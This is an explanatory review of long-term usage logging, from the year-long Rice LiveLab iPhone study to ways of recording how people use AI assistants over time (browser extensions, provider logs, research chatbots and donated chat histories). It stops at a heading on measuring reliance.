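# Year-long logging of how people use an AI assistant: whether use drifts and whether one-off evaluations miss it

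## The question and the year-long iPhone study behind it

In year-long logging, researchers continuously record how the same people use a technology over about twelve months, and interview them along the way. Researchers developed the method on mobile phones. In principle it also suits AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

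Such a record is useful because people may change how they use an assistant over time. Someone who asks it in January to fix the wording of work emails may ask it in October whether a new medication is safe to take with an old one. A test in January can show how well the assistant handles emails and how that person treats its suggestions, but not the October question or what the person did with the answer. How often people's use changes like this has to be measured, and perhaps most people find two or three uses in the first fortnight and stay with them.

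The answer would affect many people. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that around a quarter of surveyed adults in the United States and over half in the United Kingdom use AI daily, and argues for studying psychological and social effects as they emerge over time instead of in a single session. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) links the same argument to older research on interactive products, which describes users moving through three stages: orientation (learning and trying things out), incorporation into daily life, and identification, when the product has come to matter to them personally. If people take up chatbots in the same way, a study of their first week would cover only orientation.

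Usage drift is a lasting change in how much, for what or in what way people use the assistant. Temporary changes, such as those during a week of exams or a holiday, don't count. Drift in the behaviour of the same individuals is called within-person change. An average can also move because different people join or leave, even if no individual changes, which is called a composition effect. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of chatbot conversations, attributes the strong trends in its data mainly to new users. A panel, a fixed group of people whom researchers measure repeatedly, largely removes the ambiguity between within-person change and composition effects.

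Reliance means how far a person acts on the assistant's output or hands it work and decisions. It is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person who thinks little of the assistant may still paste in its answer just before a deadline. A one-off evaluation is a test of a model, or of people using it, that researchers run once, either at one moment or over a short period. An in-device logger is software on the participant's own phone or computer that records use continuously without asking the participant to do anything. It was the core of the method in the phone study that serves as the model here, though the device is one of several places where researchers can record use of an AI assistant.

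### How the Rice study worked

Engineers and psychologists at Rice University in Houston ran the LiveLab study from February 2010 to February 2011, partly with money from the US National Science Foundation. They followed 24 Rice undergraduates for all twelve months and added ten Houston Community College students for the last six. The main account, *Tales of 34 iPhone Users* (Rahmati, Shepard and colleagues, 2011), calls LiveLab the first published study to log smartphone users on the device for more than six months. That claim must be read narrowly, because the paper's own literature review describes an MIT project that logged 100 Nokia users for a year, mainly to learn where people were and who was near them.

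The 24 Rice students were 19.7 years old on average and lived in similar dormitories. The researchers wanted people who were alike in most respects but differed in family income, so they recruited 13 students with need-based scholarships and 11 without. *Exploring iPhone Usage* (Rahmati, Tossell and colleagues, 2012) reports household incomes under $60,000 for the scholarship students and over $80,000 for the others. The community-college students reported incomes of $35,000 or less. They were also older and differed in occupation and in having children, so the researchers excluded them from most of the analysis.

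Each participant received a free iPhone 3GS with 450 voice minutes a month and unlimited texts and data. In return, they had to make it their primary phone, and the team transferred their existing numbers to make this practical. Their only other instruction was to use the phone as they normally would, according to *Practical Context Awareness* (2012), another paper from the project.

Apple did not let outside software run permanently in the background, so the team "jailbroke" the phones, removing Apple's restrictions on what could run. *LiveLab* (Shepard, Rahmati and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting logger. It started when the phone booted, and the operating system restarted it whenever it stopped. It made an entry as soon as the user opened an app. Once a day, it collected the call, message and browsing histories that the phone already kept. It sampled location and battery level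 every 15 minutes by default, but only if the phone was already awake. Between 3 and 7 in the morning, it compressed the day's record, sent it to a server in the laboratory and fetched any update to its own code. The researchers could therefore change what they measured during the study without recalling the phones.

The logging used less than 5% of the battery per day. A heavier drain would have inconvenienced participants and could have distorted the data, because people use a phone less when its battery runs out by the afternoon, and the log would have recorded that reduced use instead of their normal use.

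On privacy, the team interviewed participants about what they would refuse to have logged. Their main worry was that a researcher could connect a name to a record. With that link cut, they accepted the logging of GPS location and web history, which the researchers themselves had expected to be sensitive. They drew the line at the content of emails and messages. The team then took three precautions:

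- The logger hashed names, phone numbers and email addresses: it replaced each with a code by a one-way calculation. The same contact always yielded the same code, so if a student texted her mother and rang her later, analysts could see that both went to one person without knowing who.
- It extracted features of a text on the phone itself and sent only those. Word counts and emoticons left the phone, and the messages stayed on it.
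- One group built the logger and analysed the data without dealing directly with participants. A separate group met the participants and had no access to the raw data.

The interviews explained behavior that the log alone could not. Every month the team held a focus group with a different subset of the students, and it could also call in a student whose log changed abruptly. One student's listening on Pandora, an internet radio app, rose sharply from one week to the next because the student had a new car with an iPhone dock. Another student had installed no apps and barely used the built-in ones. The researchers suspected a broken logger or a second phone, but the student just used the iPhone to make calls.

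The logs of five participants also had gaps, lasting from a few days to more than a month, because of software bugs, lost or stolen phones, travel and accidental resets. The team filled each missing day with that person's own average over the whole study. This preserves differences between people but makes the year look flatter than it was, because each filled day pulls its month towards the person's mean. Rahmati and colleagues consider the effect negligible. With five people affected, that is probably right for the group figures, though a month-long gap early on would hide much of the adoption period for that person.

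Two choices in the analysis affect how to read the results. The researchers mostly reported medians, because with 24 people a single odd case can carry an average: one student used the iPhone as her only internet connection all summer to avoid paying for a line. And to measure whether a person's pattern of use had changed, they treated each month as a list of amounts, one per app, and computed the cosine similarity between two months A and B:

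S(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the amounts of use of app i in the two months. The result runs from 0, when the months have no app in common, to 1, when each app's share of use is the same in both. A student who doubles their use of every app still scores 1, because the measure depends only on those shares.

### Nine design decisions

The psychologists on the team turned their experience into a checklist in *Getting Real* (Tossell, Kortum and colleagues, 2012). It covers nine decisions researchers have to make that can raise or lower the risk of reactivity, which is when people change their behaviour because they know they are being measured.

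| Consideration | The decision | What Tossell and colleagues recommend for natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | What to record and what to leave out | Physical data such as times, durations and word counts, with little or no content |
| Privacy | How to treat data that participants find sensitive | Explain the purpose and the anonymisation beforehand; strip content and identities on the phone |
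| Obtrusiveness | Whether collection interrupts people | Fully automatic recording, with no tasks for the participant |
| Interface | Familiar or new | The standard interface, unchanged throughout |
| Tasks | Who decides what people do | The participants |
| Technology | Whose device, and how central to their lives | A current phone that serves as their main one, with incentives to keep it so |
| Participants | Whom to recruit and what they know | Fully informed people without earlier ties to the researchers |
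| Setting | Laboratory or daily life | Daily life |
| Study duration | From a single task to several years | Generally longer, so that the awareness of measurement fades and rare events have time to occur |

These recommendations describe one end of a scale, and Tossell and colleagues accept that a study with another aim may sit elsewhere on it. Someone testing a new interface, for example, can hardly keep the interface fixed. LiveLab also departed from some of the advice. It ran focus groups every month, although the paper recommends that meetings ideally take place only before and after the logging. Most participants (89%) strongly disagreed that the measurement had changed their normal behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a self-report, and the same paper criticises self-reports at some length.

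Study duration matters more for an AI assistant than its place at the bottom of the list suggests. A person may ask about medication only twice a year, so a four-week study will miss those questions for most people even if nobody's habits drift.

### What changed over the year

Participants experimented heavily in the first two months. They tried almost all of the built-in apps within two weeks and kept adding others from Apple's App Store for the rest of the study. Over the year the 24 students installed more than 3,400 apps and removed 62% of them, a fifth within a day of installation. Games made up over half of the installations but only about 5% of use. A researcher who collected the phones after eight weeks would have recorded only the early period of heavy experimentation.

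The mid-study paper, by contrast, gives limited evidence that people settle quickly. Shepard and colleagues found that by the end of the first week, participants had already opened more than 79% of the apps they would use most over the first eight weeks. The ranking did not cover later use, so it could not include an app that became important only in the autumn.

The papers do not establish whether overall phone use rose during the year. *Tales of 34 iPhone Users* reports that app use rose significantly, both in launches and in hours, while web use fell significantly. The 2012 conference paper formally tested the combined number of app launches and web visits across the four quarters of the year and found no overall effect of time. The two results can both be right, because the rise in app use and the fall in browsing may cancel out in the combined total.

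Web use fell partly because students switched from websites to apps. Between the first month and the third, the median number of visits to Facebook's web pages dropped to a quarter of its earlier level, while use of the Facebook app doubled. Browser logs alone would have made it look as if the students had lost interest in Facebook. Logging an AI assistant in only one place can mislead in the same way if people also reach it through others. The rest of the fall seems to reflect disappointment with ordinary websites on the phone. Visits to them declined while visits to versions built for phones held fairly steady, and an ordinary page required the phone to download about three times as much data.

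The fall was also uneven across the group. Students from lower-income families began with much higher web use than the others and fell to about the same level. In the statistical test, income and time had an effect only in combination (F(3, 66) = 4.60, p = .01). The community-college students hardly used the web at first, began using it regularly in their second full month, and by the sixth month exceeded the Rice students' use by 260%. Web use therefore moved in opposite directions in two groups of students who lived in the same city and had the same phone and service plan. Studying only one group would have produced a clear finding that didn't apply to the other.

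App use dropped noticeably from May to July, during the university's summer break. Shepard and colleagues, writing partway through the study, reported that interactive use (time with the screen on and the phone off its charger) fell gradually for six months and then rose after the seventh, when term began. If the study had ended in July, the natural conclusion would have been that the novelty of an iPhone wears off in half a year.

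Even a full year of data cannot fully separate the effect of owning the phone for five months from the effect of summer, because all 24 students got their phones in February and reached their fifth month in June. The rebound in the autumn suggests that the time of year is the better explanation. A second summer of data, or a group that started at another time of year, would have settled the question. The community-college students started in September, but they differed from the others in too many ways to serve as that comparison.

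Each student's use narrowed over the year. In a given month, a student's top app typically took about 40% of app use and the top ten took more than 90%, and the top ten's share rose as the year went on. Web use narrowed in the same way, with about 87% going to the top ten sites. The mix did not shift much, though. The median similarity between one month and the next stayed roughly stable, and so did the similarity between the first month and each later one, which should have declined month by month if people had been drifting steadily away from where they began.

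This is the study's best evidence against large drift and deserves weight, but the formula makes small changes hard to detect. Because it squares the amounts, the biggest items dominate the result. Suppose a student opens the messaging app 100 times and the browser 60 times in one month, then does the same the next month but also opens a new health app five times. The similarity between the two months is √(13,600 / 13,625), or 0.999. The measure is good at detecting a switch from texting to gaming, but it will not detect a small new use, however much that use matters to the person.

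### What the students reported and what the phones recorded

The study also found a reason to be wary of relying on questionnaires. The researchers asked participants which apps mattered most to them and told them to consider every app on the phone. Three quarters named apps that helped them function at university: the alarm clock, email, the calendar and the university's own app. Nobody named text messaging, although it accounted for 28% of all app launches and 14% of usage time.

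Rahmati and colleagues see this as something self-reporting misses. A second comparison, by Tossell and colleagues, complicates that interpretation. They asked participants to estimate how their use divided among five categories and compared the estimates with the log.

| Category | Share of time, estimated | Share of time, logged | Share of launches, estimated | Share of launches, logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
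| Text messages | 26% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| Phone calls | 17% | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| Email | 19% | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| Web | 18% | 6% | 19% | 6% |
| Everything else | 20% | 61% | 17% | 43% |

When asked about amounts, people put text messaging first among the named categories and even overestimated it. They knew they texted constantly but did not think of it as important, perhaps because it had become too ordinary to notice. Questions about importance and frequency measure different things, so a researcher who asks people which uses of an assistant matter to them should not expect to learn which uses are most frequent.

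The estimates were poor. Participants estimated email's share of time at nearly five times the true figure, and they thought miscellaneous uses took up a fifth of the time when they actually took up three fifths. Tossell and colleagues still consider people fairly accurate at ranking their communication apps, but the group averages only partly support this. Among the four named categories, phone calls ranked first by logged time and last by estimate.

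Usage logs can also mislead, because heavy use can be mistaken for satisfaction. The community-college students used their phones the most, about 122 minutes a day, compared with 77 for the lower-income Rice students and 53 for the higher-income ones. Yet they gave the phone an average of 61 on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, while both Rice groups gave it about 80. Nine of the ten community-college students complained about the battery, which they were draining faster than the other groups.

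The most striking change of opinion concerned studying. *Study of first-time smartphone users reveals devices may be detrimental to learning process* (Mccaig, 2015), a release on a later paper from the project, reports how the 24 students rated statements about the iPhone before they received it and again a year later, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the phone would help, or had helped, them get better grades fell from 3.71 to 1.54. The ratings for doing well on tests fell from 3.88 to 1.68, and those for homework from 3.14 to 1.49. Agreement that the phone would distract, or had distracted, them from school tasks rose from 1.91 to 4.03.

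These ratings are opinions, and the release gives no measured grades to compare them with. The study also had no comparison group without phones, so a student who had a hard year may have blamed the phone for it. The ratings do show that a survey in February 2010 would have produced a confident, favourable verdict that the same students rejected twelve months later. Because the two questionnaires were one-off measurements a year apart, they can't show when opinions changed. The students may have turned against the phone by Easter or only at final exams.

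The description of the group as first-time users is also a little imprecise. Halfway through the study, Shepard and colleagues counted 25 participants, 18 of whom had not owned a smartphone before. Later papers describe 24 participants, all new to smartphones. If the 24 are the original group minus one person, at least six of them had some experience to base their February expectations on.

### Earlier and larger phone studies

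About two years before LiveLab, some of the same researchers had seen use move in the opposite direction. For *A Longitudinal Study of Non-Voice Mobile Phone Usage by Teens* (2010), Rahmati and Zhong gave Windows Mobile phones to 14 teenagers in a poor neighbourhood of Houston for just over four months in 2007 and 2008. (The number is 12 in the LiveLab papers.) Use was highest in the first week, fell quickly, and took about six weeks to level off.

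The logger in that study was much cruder. The researchers decided against recording which apps the teenagers used, because it would have made recruitment difficult or even impossible. Instead, they recorded whether the screen was on, and if it stayed on for two minutes or more, they inferred that the phone was being used for something other than calls. They relied on focus groups, held every three weeks, to learn what the teenagers were doing.

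Rahmati and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two studies to the far greater supply of apps on the iPhone. That is plausible, since the teenagers said they grew bored with their few games. But the teenagers also had no mobile data plan and depended on patchy Wi-Fi, while the students had unlimited data everywhere. Either the supply of apps or the internet access could explain why the teenagers' early excitement faded and the students' lasted.

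The older study explains better than LiveLab why early impressions go wrong. Rahmati and Zhong name four factors that determine how long people take to reach a settled view of a feature: the skill it demands, how far its value depends on being in a particular situation, how visible it is, and the bias people start with. Instant messaging illustrates the second and fourth. The teenagers loved it on their computers and pressed the researchers for help in getting it to work on the phone, but gave it up within weeks because it disconnected whenever they walked anywhere. By contrast, they dismissed the phone's word processor at first, as did a separate group of ten teenagers who saw the phone in a single session, but by the middle of the study the participants were writing homework on it. They had apparently learned to type in the meantime. They averaged 28 words a minute at the end, against 18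 for the single-session group, whose speed the researchers used as a stand-in because they had not measured the participants' own starting speed.

Anyone relying on a usability test from the first week would therefore have made the mistake of recommending instant messaging and dropping the word processor. A similar test of an AI assistant could mislead in the same way, because writing a useful request takes practice and the situations in which an assistant fails badly may not arise for months.

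In a much larger study, *Real World Longitudinal iOS App Usage Study at Scale*, Kim, Gluck and colleagues (2019) analysed usage records from 166,006 iPhones and iPads (the abstract gives 162,006) from August 2012 to October 2016. The owners had installed a privacy app on jailbroken devices and agreed to share their data. The share of iPhone time spent in productivity apps fell from 31.5% to 4.5%, mostly because people spent less time in Apple's mail app, while the share spent in photo and video apps rose from 3.2% to 10.2%. From 2015 each category's share held fairly steady, though use of individual apps within the categories continued to rise and fall.

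Kim and colleagues then compared individual people with this average. For each person and category, they divided the standard deviation of the monthly share of time by that person's mean. Across categories, this ratio averaged 88% for individual iPhone users and 35% for the hypothetical average user. They conclude that individuals change much more than the population does and that short studies are a poor guide to long-term behaviour.

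The comparison shows that individuals' use varied, but not that it drifted, which would mean a lasting change. A standard deviation ignores the order of the months, so someone who plays games every second month gets a high score without having drifted. One person's monthly figures are also noisier than an average over tens of thousands of people, in which the noise cancels. At the population level, some of the decline in productivity apps may be due to changes in who was in the dataset. Devices entered and left it over the four years, and it contains no ages, occupations or interviews that would help to check this. Kim and colleagues could link devices to people only from January 2014, when the app began to store an identifier that survived a change of phone.

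Wagner, Rice and Beresford, who built Device Analyzer, an open logging tool for Android phones, likewise found that behaviour varied considerably between users and over time. None of these larger collections replaces a study like LiveLab, whose researchers could phone a student and ask about Pandora.

### How far the iPhone study carries

The year-long results come from only 24 undergraduates at one university, nearly all the same age. The students had free phones and free unlimited data, and people who pay for each megabyte might well have explored less and settled into regular habits sooner. Rahmati and colleagues say that the method takes a lot of money and administrative work and suits only small groups. They also warn against drawing conclusions from studies shorter than about three months in which researchers hand out devices, because people explore more, and more widely, in the first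 months than later. That warning fits their adoption data well, but it less obviously applies to people who already own the device or who have been using a chatbot for two years when the study begins.

Another limit matters more for AI assistants, which people use for many purposes within a single app. On a phone, a researcher can tell roughly what someone is doing from the name of the app, so LiveLab could follow people's purposes through the year without reading anything they wrote. Its privacy measures depended on this, because an analyst can still count calls using hashed phone numbers but can learn almost nothing from a hashed question to a chatbot. If LiveLab's logger were installed on a phone today, it would record only the assistant app's name, when it opened and how long it stayed open, both for the emails in January and for the medication questions in October.

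## Choosing where to record the use of an AI assistant

An app-launch log does not record what people ask an assistant, so researchers have to capture the conversation itself or a description made from it. A typed question appears on the person's screen, often inside a web page, and then travels to the company that runs the assistant, which usually stores it in the person's account. Researchers can record the question at any of these points or ask the person for a copy of the stored history. They can also run their own chatbot, so that the question reaches them first.

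Where a study records use determines which conversations it misses. Suppose a woman uses Copilot in her office software to tidy an email, ChatGPT in her laptop's browser to plan a trip, and ChatGPT's phone app to ask whether two medicines are safe together. A browser extension would probably record only the conversation about the trip. OpenAI's logs would hold the conversations about the trip and the medicines but not the one about the email.

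### A logger on the phone or computer

LiveLab's logger needed a jailbroken iPhone. Without jailbreaking, a logger can record only what the operating system permits. But jailbreaking weakens a phone's security, which is a lot to ask of people who now keep banking and health apps on their phones.

Android lets an app see which other apps the owner opened and when, once the owner grants permission in the settings. An app can also read text on the screen through Android's accessibility services, which exist mainly for people with disabilities. Google restricts the use of these services in its app store. On Apple's iOS, an ordinary app cannot read what another app displays or stores. Both systems allow screen recording, but the owner has to approve it and the phone shows an indicator while it runs. Reading conversations in the background for a year is therefore unrealistic on an iPhone. The rules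 also change with new versions of both systems, so a team should test on current phones and expect something to break during the year.

Screen capture is easier on a computer, where an approved program can generally keep running in the background. The program takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, and a second program turns the pictures into text. A classifier (a program, here usually a language model, that assigns each conversation or message to a category) then picks out the conversations with an assistant. Screen capture is the only method that records every assistant a person uses on the device, including Copilot inside office software. It misses use on devices without the program and speech that never appears as text. It also records everything else on the screen, such as messages from a friend who has not agreed to take part.

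A logger can record one person's use for as long as they keep it installed, but it can't recover anything from before they installed it. The participant decides whether it runs, within the limits set by the operating system's maker.

### A browser extension

A browser extension is a narrow kind of in-device logger and probably the most practical one. It is a small add-on program that can read the web pages a person opens. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all run as web pages, so an extension can record conversations with them without capturing the whole screen.

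Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe an extension for the Chrome browser called BITE. They wanted to know whether people judge an answer differently after they have acted on it, so BITE asks questions as well as recording:

1. When the participant sends a prompt and the answer appears, the extension copies the text from the parts of the page that hold messages.
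2. A language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, or into "other".
3. If the conversation belongs to one of the nine topics, a pop-up asks the participant to rate the answer for accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and similar qualities. The participant can ignore it.
4. The extension also reads the emails that the participant opens in Gmail. If an email has the same topic as an earlier conversation and shares enough words with it, a second pop-up shows the old answer and asks for a new rating.
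5. The second pop-up also asks whether the participant will share the record of relevant sites visited between the two moments. Until the participant agrees, that record stays in the browser.

The test for shared words is the Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that both texts contain divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The second pop-up appears when J exceeds 0.5, so two texts cannot match if they differ greatly in length. If a conversation contains 400 different words and a hotel confirmation email contains 150, the score cannot exceed 150/400, or 0.375, even if every word of the email also occurs in the conversation. A matching email also does not prove that the participant followed the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a sign that something related may have happened.

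Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected a second rating for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first. The trust rating changed in 40 of these 71 cases and fell in 32 of the 40 (p = .045). This is weak evidence, because trust was the only one of five qualities to pass the usual significance threshold, and only narrowly. Eight people are also too few to establish much. For example, all 29 changes in the clarity rating were downward, but the test still gave p = .068, presumably because it compared people instead of single ratings.

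One participant's experience shows the need for follow-up questions more clearly than the statistics do. An estate agent asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and, fully confident in the answer, emailed it to colleagues. One of them then told her that the policy had been repealed. A log of the conversation would contain her question and a plausible answer, but no sign that the answer was wrong.

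The questions can also change the behaviour under study. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her, and she became more critical of it. A year-long study could measure how much the pop-ups alter use by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its participants and comparing the two halves.

The largest gap in BITE's data is phone use. Some participants reported using assistants through mobile apps, which a Chrome extension cannot read. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of an extension that informs people about the environmental impact of ChatGPT, avoided this gap by telling participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for seven days. Changing people's habits this way may be tolerable for a week, but over a year it would stop them from asking some questions, such as those that occur to them on the bus, or push them to ask another assistant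 that the study does not record.

The extension also has to find the messages on a page that the company can redesign at any time. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs, updates and users' shifting needs among the obstacles to long deployments. If a redesign breaks the extension, it records nothing, just as it would if the participant had stopped using the assistant. The team would need an automatic daily check, and someone to phone the participant when new messages stop appearing in the record.

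*SearchLog* (2026) presents an extension that records web searches, including typed text and copies of pages. Its developers designed it for laboratory sessions that the researcher explicitly starts, rather than for continuous recording, because the records can contain sensitive information. They plan to add conversations with assistants.

Like a device logger, a browser extension can record one person's use from the day it is installed, but only in that browser. The participant controls it, and BITE's settings let people pause the recording or exclude websites.

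### The company's own records

A provider log needs no installation because messages already arrive at the company's server, where the company stores them with the time and a user identifier. The log covers the browser, the phone app and any other device where the person has signed in. Before an analysis, the company typically removes identifying details and has a classifier label the conversations, so its researchers work mostly with labels and counts.

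*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses nine months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. Microsoft linked each user's conversations through account logins and cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. This works well for people who sign in, but someone without an account who clears their cookies or switches from a laptop to a phone can appear as a new person.

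The data did not mark anyone's first conversation either. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everyone who appeared in the first three months and assumed that most people who appeared later were new. This is sensible, but a person who tried Copilot in the autumn of 2023 and came back in May would still count as a beginner. So would someone new to Copilot who had used ChatGPT daily for a year.

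A company's log also covers only that company's product. If the woman in the example moves her trip planning from ChatGPT to Gemini, she will look in OpenAI's log like someone who lost interest.

Some companies have built systems that prevent anyone from looking at individuals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how Anthropic uses its own models to group conversations and report overall patterns without a person reading the raw text. They applied this method to a million conversations on Claude's website. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a stricter design. A language model runs inside a sealed part of the processor and answers set questions about each conversation, such as its topic. The system then adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

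These systems protect users well, and their monthly totals can show that health questions rose between January and October. But the totals cannot show whether the same people asked more of them or the mix of users changed. A company could in principle calculate each person's change inside the sealed system and publish only the average, which would distinguish the two while preserving much of the protection.

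The company decides who may work with its records. Hicke and Tomlinson could not release the Copilot data, so they repeated their analysis on a public dataset for other researchers to check. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls private ownership of most naturally occurring long-term data a major bottleneck. The records cover past use as far back as the company has kept them. The log alone usually doesn't show why someone's use changed, and outside researchers can't call the user to ask.

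### A free chatbot in exchange for the logs

Researchers can avoid depending on a company's records by offering a chatbot themselves. They set up a web page that forwards each message to a commercial model and returns its answer. Visitors get free access in exchange for agreeing to let the researchers keep a copy of the conversation. WildChat, the best-known collection of this kind, came from pages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and applications. It contains millions of conversations that anyone can download, and Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on this dataset.

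WildChat's weakness for long-term research is that its visitors had no accounts, so it identifies people only by the hashed internet address from which a device or household connects. A family sharing one router looks like a single user, and someone who connects from home, work and a mobile network is counted as three. A home's internet address can also change.

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.6 million users in WildChat by this measure. Nearly 95% had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. Some of the apparent one-time users may be regulars whose address changed, so there could be more long-term users, but there is no way to identify them from the data.

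Cleaning the data can also remove long-term users. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, along with those that had more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than one in 500, but about a fifth of all conversations. It probably removed some of the people who matter most to a study of long-term use, because somebody who starts one conversation every working day passes 161 in about eight months.

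Much of the traffic seems to have come from programs using the free access rather than from people in conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of requests built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots for personal judgements, removed one user who had sent more than 800 nearly identical writing requests in a day. The remaining WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its ordinary ones, perhaps because few people outside the technical world visit Hugging Face.

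Researchers can fix the identification problem by giving each participant an identifier. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents software that takes an identifier from the participant's personal link and stores it with every message and the time. If a participant forwards the link to a friend, the friend's messages end up in the same record. Researchers can also keep spoken questions, since *Dyadic* (2026), a platform for research on conversations, transcribes voice sessions automatically.

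The harder problem is keeping people for a year. Participants already have an assistant, and they may bring only some of their questions to one whose conversations researchers read. The Rice team could require students to make the free iPhone their main phone, but a research chatbot would have to stay about as good as commercial products that keep gaining features. A research chatbot does give researchers complete control over access. They can also keep the same model all year if its provider still offers it, so a change in use cannot come from a new version. However, they have no record of how participants used an assistant before their first visit.

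### Donated histories

In data donation, participants request their own stored history from a company and give researchers a copy. Karnam and colleagues used it to build InVivoGPT, a collection of ChatGPT histories from 300 people whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, a person needed at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. The procedure then ran as follows:

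1. The participant asked OpenAI for their data. Karnam and colleagues describe this as a use of the right of access in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, although about half of the participants lived in the United States.
2. The participant downloaded the files and uploaded them to the researchers' donation website. The conversations were compulsory, while uploaded files, shared conversations and ratings of answers were optional. The researchers did not collect the file with the name, phone number and email address.
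3. The participant filled in a survey about their use of chatbots.
4. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for the optional parts.

The donated files contained about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and a donor's first and last activity were 714 days apart on average. The researchers began recruiting only in July 2025, so most of this record dates from before the donors knew that anyone would study it. No other method open to outside researchers recovers years of use free of reactivity. The files also include voice conversations, so they would include the question on the bus.

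The entry rule excludes everyone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up, and light users who ask it something twice a year. All 300 donors also still counted as ChatGPT users when they joined. A sample chosen this way will tend to show lasting or growing use, because people whose use faded were less likely to be in it. By contrast, the Rice students got their phones before anyone knew who would like them, and the study kept the student who only made calls in its sample.

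Donors can also delete chats before exporting their data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* states that an export cannot restore deleted chats, and people are perhaps most likely to delete the ones they find most embarrassing. A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and a link requested through ChatGPT's settings expires after 24 hours. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* gives the same expiry and states that the link may work only once and that exports are available only through the website and the desktop program. Claude's export omits the original files that people uploaded, so a researcher may see someone ask "is this normal?" without seeing the blood test they were asking about.

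Conversations are harder to export from accounts that belong to an organisation. OpenAI offers no self-service export for its business and healthcare workspaces, and members of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can export only if an owner of the organisation allows it. University accounts matter particularly because students are convenient participants. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, export depends on the permissions that administrators set, and is unavailable if the workspace has any data residency configuration (a setting for where its data is stored). A repeat of the Rice study with students' university accounts might therefore need the university's help to obtain any conversations.

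Two other projects collected less than the full text. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered 82 adults in the United States a personal report on their 2025 conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Participants could delete any part of their histories before uploading them. Software removed identifying details, a language model wrote the summaries, and the researchers kept only the resulting analysis. Participants still worried about being judged. *LLMs as Oracles* collected even less, only message labels and times. Its tool had a language model label each message, then gave the participant the file to inspect before deciding whether to send it.

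AI-Wrapped summarised each person's whole year, so it cannot show whether March differed from November. *LLMs as Oracles* kept timestamps, so it can follow each of its 52 people month by month, across 140,834 messages in total. Neither team can reread the conversations to answer a new question or check a label, whereas Karnam and colleagues can until they delete their data. A team that plans to keep only labels should therefore choose its categories, and test its classifier on other conversations, before the first donation arrives.

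Few people complete a data donation. For *LLMs as Oracles*, 932 people started the first survey, 139 were eligible and 52 finished. Most of the 932 did not qualify, so the better measure of dropout is the 87 of 139 eligible people who never completed a donation. Fang and colleagues describe exporting data as ranging "from cumbersome to impossible".

### Agents, and how to combine the routes

Several routes miss part of the work done by agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. A person may give an agent a task, close the laptop and return three hours later. An extension or screen capture would record only the request and perhaps the result. The provider's log would normally contain the steps in between, and a trial export would show whether donated files contain them too. A count of messages will understate this kind of use, because a single message can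 start hours of work.

Combining routes can close some of the gaps. Participants could donate their history when they join and again every three months. The first donation would cover their use before the study, and the later ones would limit how much they delete before researchers receive it. Researchers could also use the donations to test for reactivity. If questions about health or money drop sharply in the month a person joins, the study itself is the likely cause. An extension or screen capture on the work computer would also record the use of assistants inside other software, as far as the employer allows it.

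Even the old app-launch log is useful in such a design. If a phone's log shows that a participant opened ChatGPT on 40 days in a quarter, but the donated history contains conversations on only 12 of them, the participant may have deleted conversations, used a second account or only reread old answers. An interviewer can ask which.

LiveLab studied iPhone use through in-device logging and repeated interviews over a full year. None of these projects combines all three. BITE had the logger and the interviews but lasted two weeks. InVivoGPT covers years, but its researchers surveyed people after they donated their data instead of interviewing them along the way. Mitchell and colleagues note that controlled studies of people and chatbots typically last only weeks.

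| Research question | Best route | Can it follow one person? | Does it recover past use? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which assistants does a person use, including those inside other software? | Screen capture on the device | Yes, on devices with the logger | No | The participant, within the operating system's limits |
| How do people judge an answer after acting on it? | Browser extension with follow-up questions | Yes, in that browser | No | The participant |
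| How does the use of one product change across a very large number of people? | Provider log | Yes, if the company links conversations to accounts | Yes, as far back as the company keeps records | The company |
| How does use change when the model stays the same? | Free chatbot run by researchers | Only if each participant has an identifier | No | The researchers |
| How did the same people's use develop before the study began? | Data donation | Yes, within the donated accounts | Yes, except for deleted conversations | The participant, within the export rules of the company and any employer or university |

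## Turning conversation logs into measures of reliance

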